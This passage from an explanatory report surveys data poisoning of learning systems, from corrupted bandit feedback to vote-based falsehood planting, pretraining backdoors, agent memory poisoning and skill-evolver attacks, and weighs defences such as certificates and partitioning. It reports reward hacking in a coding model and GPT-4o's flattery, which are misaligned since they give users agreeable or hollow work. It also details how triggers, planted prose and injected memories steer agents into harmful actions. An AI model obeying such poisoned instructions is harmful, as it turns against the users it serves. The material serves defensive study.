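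Their method runs several copies of a learner at different speeds. If C is the total amount of corruption, a slow copy is used in only one round out of C, chosen at random, so it receives on average about one unit of the corruption. The slow copy takes a long time to reach conclusions, but they are reliable, and it can eliminate options that the fast copies still rate highly. Because C is not known in advance, the method runs a series of copies, each used half as often as the one before. Its regret grows in proportion to C.

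Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the damage considerably. Their learner never permanently discards an option. It works in periods, each roughly four times as long as the last, and in each period it uses only the estimates from the one before, so false data soon loses its influence. Suppose there are ten options, the best beats each of the others by 0.1, and C is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the earlier bound on regret is 90,000 and the newer one is about 1,090. Without an attack, the newer bound would be 90. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes this form of bound, in which corruption adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it, as a standard benchmark for later methods.

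No method can avoid damage proportional to C. Lykouris and colleagues illustrate this with two options, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. The attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds, so the learner can only guess and loses C/2 on average. Gupta and colleagues' bound was higher by a factor of K, the number of options, because an attacker could use false feedback in one period to lengthen the next. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removed this factor by fixing the period lengths in advance. Earlier methods had also removed it, but they have to solve an optimisation problem in every round.

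In all three papers, the attacker must decide what to falsify before seeing the learner's current choice. An attacker who can see the choice first, as in Jun and colleagues' work, is more dangerous. Suppose there are ten options and the attacker spoils the best one's reward only when the learner picks it. With a budget of 1,000, the attacker can hide that option's quality for 1,000 tries. Since any of the ten could be the spoiled option, the learner may have to try each one about 1,000 times, so the damage is closer to 10,000.

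The newest result covers this case and also allows the true rewards to change from round to round. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) study options whose rewards depend linearly on d measurable features, such as price or length. They prove that regret over T rounds need not exceed roughly d√T + dC, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The previous best method had √(d³T) in place of d√T, which is ten times as large for 100 features.

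Di and Gu had to overcome a weakness that resembles the problem with rare failures. A standard learner of this type corrects for options it seldom tries by giving their results extra weight. If it picks an option 1% of the time, it multiplies the result by 100. An attacker who waits until the learner picks that option therefore gets 100 times the effect from the same falsification. Di and Gu's method limits how much any one result can move the estimates, and the limit does not depend on how rarely the learner chose the option. The learner still has to know a limit on C beforehand, and the version for a continuous range of options needs far too much computation to run in practice.

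Even the best of these guarantees offers little protection for a rare situation, because it limits only the total number of mistakes. In the landslide example, 300 false cases might cause a few hundred mistakes. That is negligible among 10 million interactions, but if landslide claims come up only 500 times, the agent could get most of them wrong and still meet the guarantee.

### When the feedback itself is false

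Exp3 is the best known of the bandit methods that seem to need no special protection against poisoning. It is a no-regret algorithm, which means that its average regret per round falls towards zero. This guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, including one that an adversary has designed, but it does not by itself make Exp3 immune to poisoning.

But the guarantee covers only the rewards the algorithm receives. Suppose the rental company's software chooses between two repair firms. Firm A fixes 90% of faults and firm B fixes 60%. Firm B floods the company with false complaints, so that A's recorded success rate falls to 30%. A no-regret learner will soon send nearly every job to B. Since B has the higher recorded rate, the learner's measured regret per job approaches zero. But each job sent to B loses the company 0.3 successful repairs on average, however long the learner runs.

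*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that running an algorithm on falsified rewards is equivalent to running it in a world where those rewards are true. If the attacker makes the target option the best one in that world, the algorithm's own guarantee ensures that it will almost always choose the target.

A better learner is even easier to attack. If an algorithm's regret over T rounds grows as T^α, the number of rounds in which it fails to do what the attacker wants and the attacker's total effort both grow at most as T^α, as long as the target's own results are not too poor. Ignoring constants, a learner with α = 3/4 might fail to do what the attacker wants in about 32,000 of a million rounds, while one with α = 1/2, the best possible rate, would do so in only 1,000. The attacker needs to know only how fast the algorithm's regret grows, not which algorithm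 is running.

An attacker can also gain without increasing the learner's regret. Ma and Zhou describe two products that attract equally many clicks. If one seller tricks the recommender into always showing their product, the platform gets just as many clicks, so its regret stays at zero, but the other seller loses every sale. They also report that their attack works on a version of Exp3 built to withstand corruption.

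The robust methods of Gupta and others, unlike Exp3, have guarantees about the true rewards. These guarantees assume a limit on how much of the feedback is false, and they weaken as the amount of false feedback grows. The limit is needed because no algorithm can recover the truth from feedback alone if an attacker can falsify as much of it as they like.

### A certificate against an attacker who adapts

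Bandit theory bounds the total loss. Bose and colleagues instead look for a certificate, an upper bound on the long-run average damage that holds whatever a dynamic attacker does. Such an attacker has too many possible strategies to test one by one.

They treat learning as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the next input. The state is the set of numbers the learner has learned so far. The next input comes from the attacker with probability e and from honest data otherwise. The attacker therefore faces a Markov decision process of the kind Jin and Lee use to describe the agent's own decisions, except that the actions are poisoned inputs and the reward is the damage to the learner.

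Finding the attacker's best strategy directly means solving an optimisation problem with infinitely many variables. Bose and colleagues use duality, a standard technique that turns the search for a maximum into a search for an upper bound. Choose any function λ that assigns a number to each state. The attacker's long-run average damage is then at most the largest value, over all states and all permitted hostile inputs, of

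damage now + expected λ after the next update − λ now.

This works because the rises and falls in λ cancel out over a long run, so adding them does not change the average damage. An average cannot exceed the largest value it contains, so a calculation about one step covers strategies of any length.

In the heating example, the damage is the shift s, and hostile claims lie at most R above the true value. If the next hostile claim lies z above the true value, the expected shift after the next case is (1 − h)s + hez. With λ = s/h, the expected change in λ is −s + ez, and adding the damage s leaves ez. Since z is at most R, the certificate is eR, the same $0.50 as before. Any other choice of λ also gives a valid bound, though it may be less useful. With λ = 0, for example, the bound is the worst possible shift, $10.

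Bose and colleagues measure damage by the squared error and search numerically for the best λ among quadratic functions. They then design the learner by picking the settings that minimise ordinary loss plus a constant times the certificate. A larger constant puts more weight on security. Because nobody knows the future data, they average this sum over a collection of similar learning problems.

The settings include the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, a constant pull towards a default value. In the heating example, a pull towards $50 with a strength of one quarter would move the estimate only 80% of the way from $50 to the average incoming amount, cutting the attacker's shift from $0.50 to $0.40. But if heating failures really became more serious and the right amount rose to $60, the estimate would stop at $58.

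When a learner is estimating an average, the adjustable defence is random noise added to each update. Bose and colleagues report that learners with tuned noise did much better under attack than learners without it, in tests on 50 randomly generated problems with 20 dimensions. This result is hard to reconcile with their own model, because the noise averages out to zero and so does not reduce the shift. An attacker could respond as if the noise were absent, and the learner would then have both the old error and the noise. The benefit presumably depends on the attack they simulated.

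The other tests concern linear classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes by adding up weighted features. The researchers tuned the settings on some pairs of classes and tested them on others. With handwritten digits, for example, they tuned on pairs such as 4 and 9 and tested on 1 and 7. They tried 25 combinations of learning rate and regularisation and computed certificates for poisoning rates from 1% to 5%. Then they ran three kinds of attack, two that searched for the most damaging input and one that flipped labels. The measured loss always stayed below the certificate, as it should. The certificates also showed that badly chosen settings left some learners vulnerable.

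One experiment closely resembles language model training. Bose and colleagues trained a simple reward model on HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers. An existing language model, BERT, turned each question and answer into a list of numbers, and the reward model learned only how to weight those numbers. The certificate covers this last, linear step. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, so the certificate does not cover a reward model that trains all its layers, or a chatbot trained on poisoned ratings.

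Within these limits, the certificate is strong because it allows for an attacker who knows everything and adapts perfectly. But someone still has to supply the right value of e, the hostile share. A few per cent may be reasonable for the image tests, where the attacker tried to increase the error on ordinary data. The method can also measure damage on a selected type of case, such as landslide claims. If the learner handles those claims separately, their certificate would have to assume a hostile share of 60%, not 0.003%.

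### Limiting what any record can do

Other defences limit the influence of each record without modelling the attacker's strategy. In one, developers partition the data, train a separate model on each part and take a majority vote of their predictions. Each hostile record lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 601 models all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, 300 hostile records can change at most 300 votes, leaving a majority of at least 301 for the original answer.

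In the landslide example, this would stop the attacker but also prevent the system from learning. The 200 genuine failures can reach at most 200 of the 601 models. At least 401 models would have no landslides in their training data and would still refuse refunds, so refusal would win the vote. With only 50 parts, each model would receive about four genuine failures, which might be enough to learn something, but it would also receive about six fakes.

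Developers can also partition by time. Wang and Feizi limit how long an attack lasts instead of how many records it contains. If 52 models are each trained on one week of data, an attack that lasts three weeks can change only three votes, even if it involves a million records. But a genuine new type of failure would have to keep occurring for 27 weeks before most of the models had learned from it. Bose and colleagues consider Wang and Feizi's work the closest to their own, but note that its attacker poisons a stored dataset all at once and cannot react to what the system learns.

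Differential privacy, developed to protect personal data, adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by no more than a fixed factor. Bose and colleagues cite work by Xie and others showing that this can also give statistical guarantees against poisoning in some limited settings. The guarantee weakens as the number of hostile records grows. If one record can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.001, 300 records can change it by a factor of up to 1.35.

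That would protect well against the 300 fakes, but the same rule applies to honest records. The 200 genuine failures could raise the chance that the agent handles landslides correctly by a factor of at most 1.22. If it used to get 10% of such claims right, it would now get at most about 12% right. For a common problem with 10,000 honest examples, the permitted factor is more than 20,000, so the limit hardly matters. The rule therefore mainly restricts what the agent can learn about rare cases. This follows from the definition, so more efficient training cannot avoid it.

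Privacy noise also doesn't show whether a record is genuine. In local differential privacy, each user's device adds noise to its data before sending a report, so the company never receives the original data. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* describes attackers who create fake users and send fabricated reports in the expected format, and the server counts these reports along with the real ones.

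Partitioning and privacy noise treat all records alike, so they cannot limit the effect of 300 manufactured failures without also limiting the effect of 200 genuine ones. To limit only the manufactured ones, a company needs some evidence of which failures really happened, or at least a way to stop one person from supplying hundreds of them.

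## Poisoning through user feedback and other training data

Researchers can calculate how far an attacker can shift a running average or a linear classifier, but nobody has derived comparable limits for a language model with billions of weights. The evidence on language models comes from experiments in which researchers poison a model and measure what it learns, and from a few incidents in real products.

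### Teaching a falsehood by voting

When a company trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, outsiders seem to have little power over the result. Users can only rate answers, not write them, and each user supplies a small share of the ratings. Many researchers have also thought of preference tuning as a way to change a model's tone and manner rather than its knowledge.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this view with an attacker who can only write prompts and vote. The attacker gives the model a true answer and a false one, asks it to choose between them at random, and votes for the false answer whenever it comes up. If the company trains on these votes, the model may become more likely to give the false answer when someone asks the question directly.

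For the method to work, the prompt must resemble the question the attacker cares about, or the change will not carry over to that question. The model must also give the false answer often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not every time, because rewarding an answer the model always gives changes almost nothing.

A simplified calculation shows why an even split works best. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p and the true one otherwise, and a single internal score s sets that probability through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−s). Training on a thumbs-up raises the logarithm of p, whose slope with respect to s is 1 − p. A vote therefore moves the score a lot if the false answer was unlikely and hardly at all if it was nearly certain. But the attacker can cast the vote only when the false answer appears, which happens with probability p. The average push per attempt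 is

p(1 − p),

which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. If the model would make the false claim only once in a thousand attempts, the average push is about 0.001. One request for a random choice is then worth about 250 attempts at waiting for the claim to appear unprompted.

Hillel and colleagues give a slightly different reason. Their main training method, KTO, learns from single upvotes and downvotes. It computes a reward for each answer by comparing the model's probability of giving that answer with a frozen copy's probability. They argue that the attack benefits from prompts where this reward starts near zero. But the model and its copy normally start out identical, so the starting reward is zero for every answer and cannot explain why uncertain answers are special.

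Models do follow such instructions. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of 150 attempts, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a smaller open model, did so in about 47%. Zephyr-7B, another open model, included the false claim in 68% of its answers, sometimes with extra text around it.

### What the votes changed

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, which has 7 billion weights. The researchers built a simulated log of 2,000 rated answers rather than collecting live votes. Of these answers, 200 (10%) came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary ratings. Training took less than an hour on one high-end chip.

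One of the false claims was that an invented animal, the wag, lives in the jungles of Africa. Given a choice between a claim of this kind and a statement that wags do not exist, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time afterwards. The figure after training was 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to each prompt. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a company that checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack. The researchers also tried false financial news and code with a security flaw.

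| What the attacker rewarded | Choice between two answers | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | 5% before, 51% or 65% after | Almost never |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Almost never |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

A model guessing between two answers would pick the wrong one half the time. The 51% for the wag therefore means that the model no longer favoured the true answer, but not that it had adopted the false one.

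The open-ended results are also much weaker for false facts than for code. When the researchers asked about the wag or the financial news without offering a choice, the model went back to its pre-attack answers. This held for training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even with 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers, but an attacker who supplies half of all ratings has far more influence than an ordinary user.

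Preference tuning can teach new facts if the attacker can add training data directly. When the researchers added examples pairing the plain question with the false answer, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-answer tests and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones. The voting attacker does worse because the votes are on an artificial task, in which the model picks randomly between two given sentences, and what it learns there only partly carries over to ordinary questions.

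Insecure code was easier to teach. The flaw was a setting that stops a program from checking that it is connected to the genuine website, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it has already learned than to override its existing knowledge with a new idea. Votes may therefore be most dangerous where a model already has both a good habit and a bad one, because the attacker only needs to make the bad one more likely.

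A company's choice of training method could also make a large difference. Under DPO, which trains the model directly on comparisons between answers, the same 10% of poison produced figures for the invented animal of only 11% in the two-answer test and 5% in open-ended answers. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51% or 65%. Still, the DPO result shows that the weakness is not confined to one method.

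Mixing the poisoned examples with ordinary ratings gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, against 34% without poisoning. The baseline is high because small models already tend to make things up about financial events. Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. They think this is because ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract the poisoned ones. The attacker probably supplied nearly all the examples about the false news, even though these made up about 1% of the data.

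One person could cast 100 or 200 votes in a few days. At NVIDIA, whose internal assistant received 495 thumbs-down in three months, that many votes would have been a large part of the evidence. It is less clear how they would affect ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The experiments used at most 10,000 clean ratings, and the researchers could not test the safeguards that commercial systems may have.

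### A few hundred documents

Besides votes, attackers can use the public web to get text into the training data. Large models first learn from enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers used to describe attacks on this stage by the share of the text that the attacker controls. By that measure, larger models looked safer because they are trained on more text, and even 0.1% of a huge collection is more than most attackers could plant.

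In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data or on their number. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were generally trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of some ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack counted as a success if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

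The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of chosen examples. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

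A likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no evidence about what should follow the trigger. Adding more clean text does not help, just as more honest complaints about heating would not correct a false lesson about landslides.

Souly and colleagues note that writing gibberish is easy for a model to learn, and that a more complicated behavior might need more examples. They also note that they did not check whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German gradually weakened as they continued training on clean text.

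### When 250 is not enough

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder goal through a complete training process. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then used only clean data to train them into agents that type commands on a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a hostile program whenever a request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path can occur naturally on the victim's machine, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything after release.

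In five training runs with 250 poisoned documents, including two runs with a different trigger, the finished agents never ran the hostile program. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about half a million documents, the largest agent produced the hostile command in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. The 32-attempt rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest, so larger models were easier to poison at the same share. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on what the documents are meant to teach the model, and 250 is not a general threshold.

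The form of the poison also mattered. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how some system works, led to the 92.7% figure, while sample conversations that showed the agent obeying the trigger led to only 3.2%. A filter that searches only for fake conversations would therefore miss the more effective kind of poison.

Poisoning faded more easily when it taught a vaguer lesson. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. Pretrained models of all sizes leaned towards the attacker's choice. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Model size had the opposite effect in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but the two teams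 differed in their goals, models and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains this.

Graf and colleagues also asked how easily an outsider can get text into a training set. They examined nearly 182,000 web pages from a large public crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They simulated planted comments, without posting any, and ran the pages through standard data-cleaning software. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting tools could do. Placing half a million documents would take nearly 400 million attempts.

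### When clean data helps the attacker

Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets one that fell out of use after the 19th century. Earlier work had found that such training can make a model talk like someone from that century on unrelated subjects. Here, only 8.1% of answers to Michael were in the old style. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got current bird names, the old style appeared in 71.9% of answers to Michael and remained rare for everyone else.

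In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the question about birds always occur together, so training can link the old style to either. It links it mainly to the bird question, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the bird question without the old style, which leaves Michael as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

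L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)).

Here n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that closely matches the poison. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 matching examples. In a real experiment of that size, which taught a model to answer Michael in German, the rate rose from 0% to 72%.

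The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 in the German experiment, and most of the results come from two small models and artificial data. But in a learning loop, honest users would supply the matching clean examples, so the attacker wouldn't have to. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of feedback by training on it alone could find it harmless, then create a backdoor by adding it to the rest of the training data.

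### When the share does matter

Some attacks depend on the attacker's share of the data. As Clarke and colleagues point out, Rando and Tramèr found in 2023 that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to plant a general-purpose backdoor in a model trained through human feedback. The threshold might differ for other methods, other backdoors or larger datasets, but this result is a reason not to apply Souly and colleagues' number to every kind of feedback.

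The share also matters to an attacker who wants to damage a model's performance in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corruption. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

Δ ≈ Cε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If C and a stay the same, an attacker who wants to do equal damage to a training set ten times as large needs ten times as much poison.

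Halder and colleagues prove that in a smooth model, the damage should normally grow with the square of the share of poisoned data, because a well-trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where a small shift in any direction raises the loss very little. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and the researchers suggest that rare but informative examples are the reason. Broad damage therefore requires poisoning a lot of data, and it is also easy to notice, so targeted attacks are a greater threat to a large service.

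### Blocking a lesson in advance

Poisoning can also stop a system from learning something later. A continual-learning network learns new categories one after another without being retrained from scratch. It needs enough stability to keep old knowledge and enough plasticity to add to it. Earlier attacks on such networks made them forget what they had learned. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) designed six attacks that also interfere with current or future learning, and tested them in 4,480 runs on small images.

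The simplest attack uses false labels. If a network learns handwritten digits in order, an attacker can label all the 2s as 9s. When the real 9s arrive, the network has already linked that label to a different shape. In the worst case, accuracy on the later digit fell by 62 percentage points. With small colour photographs, accuracy fell by up to 40 points for one of the three learning methods. A second attack keeps the label "2" but replaces the pictures with 9s. It worked best when the network learned the two digits far apart, and poisoning the first digit cut accuracy on the last by 60 points.

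Kluss and Bunzel warn that such attacks are hard to detect because they affect a category that the network hasn't learned yet. This is only partly convincing, because both attacks replaced the labels or pictures for a whole category, and a network that had seen every 2 labelled as a 9 would fail an ordinary test on 2s.

The other four attacks change the pixels of some images so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They require a copy of the model, which the attacker might have to reconstruct from its answers. When the altered images belonged to the category under attack, accuracy on that category fell almost to zero. When the attacker altered an earlier category to sabotage the next one, accuracy on the next category sometimes fell by up to about 10 points, but often barely changed and occasionally rose. These attacks also damaged the network's performance on the earlier category,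 which a test could reveal. Sabotaging a category the network has yet to learn is therefore possible in small experiments, but nobody has yet shown a version of this attack that is both strong and hidden.

### Bad lessons from honest users

OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. This was not an attack, and there is no sign that anyone voted dishonestly. Many people presumably gave a thumbs-up because they enjoyed an answer that agreed with them. The episode does not show how much harm the votes alone caused, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

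OpenAI's release checks also did not include a test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its trial with a small group of users measured their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the new version. Because ratings had also helped to train the model, a version that had learned to please raters was likely to do well in the trial. The trial could not show whether the answers people liked were good for them. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good.

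The episode matters for security because the training signal changed the behaviour of a product with hundreds of millions of users without any false data. Checks for fake accounts would not have helped, since the votes could all have come from real people giving their sincere opinions. An attacker might exploit the same weakness by organising real users to reward a tendency the model already has.

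Cursor's coding model had a related problem called reward hacking, in which training reinforces behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended work. The broken tool commands and the questions that put off risky edits came from gaps in how the company recorded and scored the model's work, not from an attacker. In their March 2026 account, Jackson and colleagues warn that live training has more such gaps than simulation, because every step from collecting data to computing the reward can contain one.

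They also argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain in live use, because users notice when their work doesn't get done, whereas cheating on a benchmark just raises the model's score. Live training brought modest improvements in a comparison with real users. The agent's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Still, their argument depends on a reward that captures what users want, and the GPT-4o episode shows that immediate approval can be a poor measure of that.

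The company is also exploring versions of the model tailored to particular organisations or types of work. These would learn from fewer people, so each person would have more influence. A dishonest employee might noticeably affect a model trained on data from a single firm, even if they could hardly affect one trained on data from all of Cursor's users.

### Tay and Gmail

In 2016, users deliberately got Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of those users, who had exploited a weakness in the system. Tay has become a standard example of poisoning, but it is weak evidence of what a model can learn from hostile users, because some of its worst posts appeared when users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning.

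The campaigns against Gmail's spam filter were also attacks, and they are closer to Hillel and colleagues' experiment because the attackers used false feedback. Google's Elie Bursztein reported in 2018 that spammers had marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" in the hope that the filter would learn to let such messages through. He counted at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers presumably needed so many false reports because millions of honest users were rating the same kinds of message, whereas no honest user had ever rated an answer about a wag.

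## Poisoning agents that learn from their own experience

Some agents learn by writing notes instead of changing their model's weights, and an attacker can poison these agents too. Anyone who can influence the notes may be able to change how the agent treats its next customer.

### From a task to a rule

These agents learn in four steps. After a task, the agent writes down what happened and what it concludes. It then turns one or more of these records into a general rule or skill. The software around the model stores the result. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the notes that look relevant and adds them to the model's instructions.

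Each step can go wrong. Suppose a guest tells the rental company's agent that a snowed-in mountain pass ruined her trip because nobody had checked the road report. If she invented the story, the agent records a false event. Even if the story is true, the agent may generalise too far and check the roads before every booking, even for city flats in July. The software may merge the rule with others and lose track of who told the story, as happened in the IBM pipeline. Later it may retrieve the rule for a guest who only mentioned a mountain bike.

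Developers accept these risks because learning from experience improves performance. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a system that extracts strategies from both successes and failures, and reports consistent gains. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of such learning before attacking it. A simple agent built on GPT-4o solved 82.6% of 350 school maths problems without a memory and 91.4% when it could learn from experience, so learning removed about half of its errors. After ten poisoned conversations, it solved 40.3%. GPT-5.4, a newer model, gained less from learning but lost more under attack. Running in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it scored 96.0% without memory, 98.9% with it, and 28.6% under attack.

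Wang and colleagues express the chance that a poisoned rule spoils a later task as a product:

P(failure) ≈ P(stored) × P(retrieved) × P(applied) × P(wrong for this task).

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If the agent stores a bad rule 80% of the time, retrieves it for half of later tasks, follows it in half of those tasks, and the rule is always wrong, then one in five later tasks fails. A defender can try to reduce any of the four factors.

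### How outside text reaches memory

An outsider rarely needs direct access to an agent's memory to plant a note in it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four channels through which an agent saves what it reads.

| Why the agent writes to memory | How an outsider can use this |
|---|---|
| Someone tells it to remember something | Hide the instruction in a web page or an email |
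| Its standing orders say to save useful information | State a false fact that looks useful, such as a fake company procedure |
| A long conversation has to be summarised | Repeat a claim until the summary treats it as important |
| A finished task looks worth turning into a skill | Include a harmful step in the task |

Dash and colleagues tested these channels on OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent, with 3,240 test cases. On average, the hostile content entered memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Once there, it influenced a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

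The gap comes largely from how the two agents handle memory. Hermes saves information more readily, summarises sooner and loads its stored memory at the start of every session. These features help it on long projects but also make it easier to poison. OpenClaw looks in its memory only when it decides to search. The rates may differ in ordinary use, because both agents were tested on only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and many test cases put the hostile text straight into the prompt, labelled as outside data, instead of letting the agent find it.

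Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added one hostile passage to something an agent read, then tracked the passage's effect over many later, ordinary tasks. They tested five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna. Four of the systems stored some version of the passage in at least 97% of runs. The software retrieved it for 33% to 90% of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 8% to 21%. When a second model rewrote the passage to suit each memory system, the agent acted on it in 9% to 46% of later tasks.

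The poison also spread, because an agent that acted on the planted note sometimes wrote a second note recording that it had done so. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such notes can make a hostile instruction look like established practice.

A long history of ordinary conversations gave some protection. In a harder test with tasks from several fields, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 of them. The agent then acted on the poison in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with the memory system Letta. Clean data about other subjects had hardly weakened the poison in model training, but the prompt has room for only a limited number of notes, so ordinary notes can displace poisoned ones. Low rates per task can still add up. With the memory system Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of runs.

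Security teams have reported memory poisoning in commercial products too. Dash and colleagues cite incidents from 2025 involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, and from 2026 involving Microsoft Azure. Yang and colleagues cite *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a February 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender research team that calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Neither paper counts victims or losses, and a security report may describe a researcher's demonstration instead of a crime. These incidents are good evidence that products have this weakness, but they don't show how much harm it has done.

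### Records and rules that the attacker writes

The earliest attacks put hostile records directly into memory. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. These agents handle a new request by looking up similar past material. The lookup software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the stored records whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

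The attacker adds a few records that pair a trigger phrase with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop. An optimisation program chooses the phrase so that requests containing it are close to one another and far from all ordinary requests. The poisoned records are then the nearest neighbours of a request with the trigger, but not of ordinary requests.

Twenty poisoned records among about 23,000 were enough to attack the driving agent. Averaged over the three agents, the software retrieved only poisoned records for 81% of requests containing the trigger, and 63% of requests ended in the harm the attacker wanted, such as a collision. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues tried two defences on the driving agent, but the attack still succeeded 47% of the time against a filter for unnatural text and 50% against a program that rephrased each request.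 The attacker's main difficulty is getting the access needed to add records to the memory and put the trigger into a victim's request.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that no longer needs direct write access to the memory. The attacker only asks questions, adding text that leads the agent to write reasoning steps linking the kind of request a victim would make to the wrong outcome. The attacker shortens this text over successive questions until the agent stores the bad reasoning as its answer to a fairly plain question. When Wang and colleagues tested MINJA and AgentPoison on maths problems, MINJA succeeded on 69% of later tasks and AgentPoison on 46%. MINJA affects other people only if they share a memory with the attacker, and its developers recommend giving each user a separate memory.

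An attacker can also get the agent itself to state the hostile rule. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) studies systems in which a second program, the evolver, rewrites an agent's skills using logs of completed tasks. The attacker can submit tasks but cannot see or edit the logs or the skills. Each hostile task comes with examples in which an extra action was right only when a trigger was present. The agent has to work out the rule behind the examples, write it down and then do the task. The evolver later finds the same rule in the logs of many tasks and adds it to the skill.

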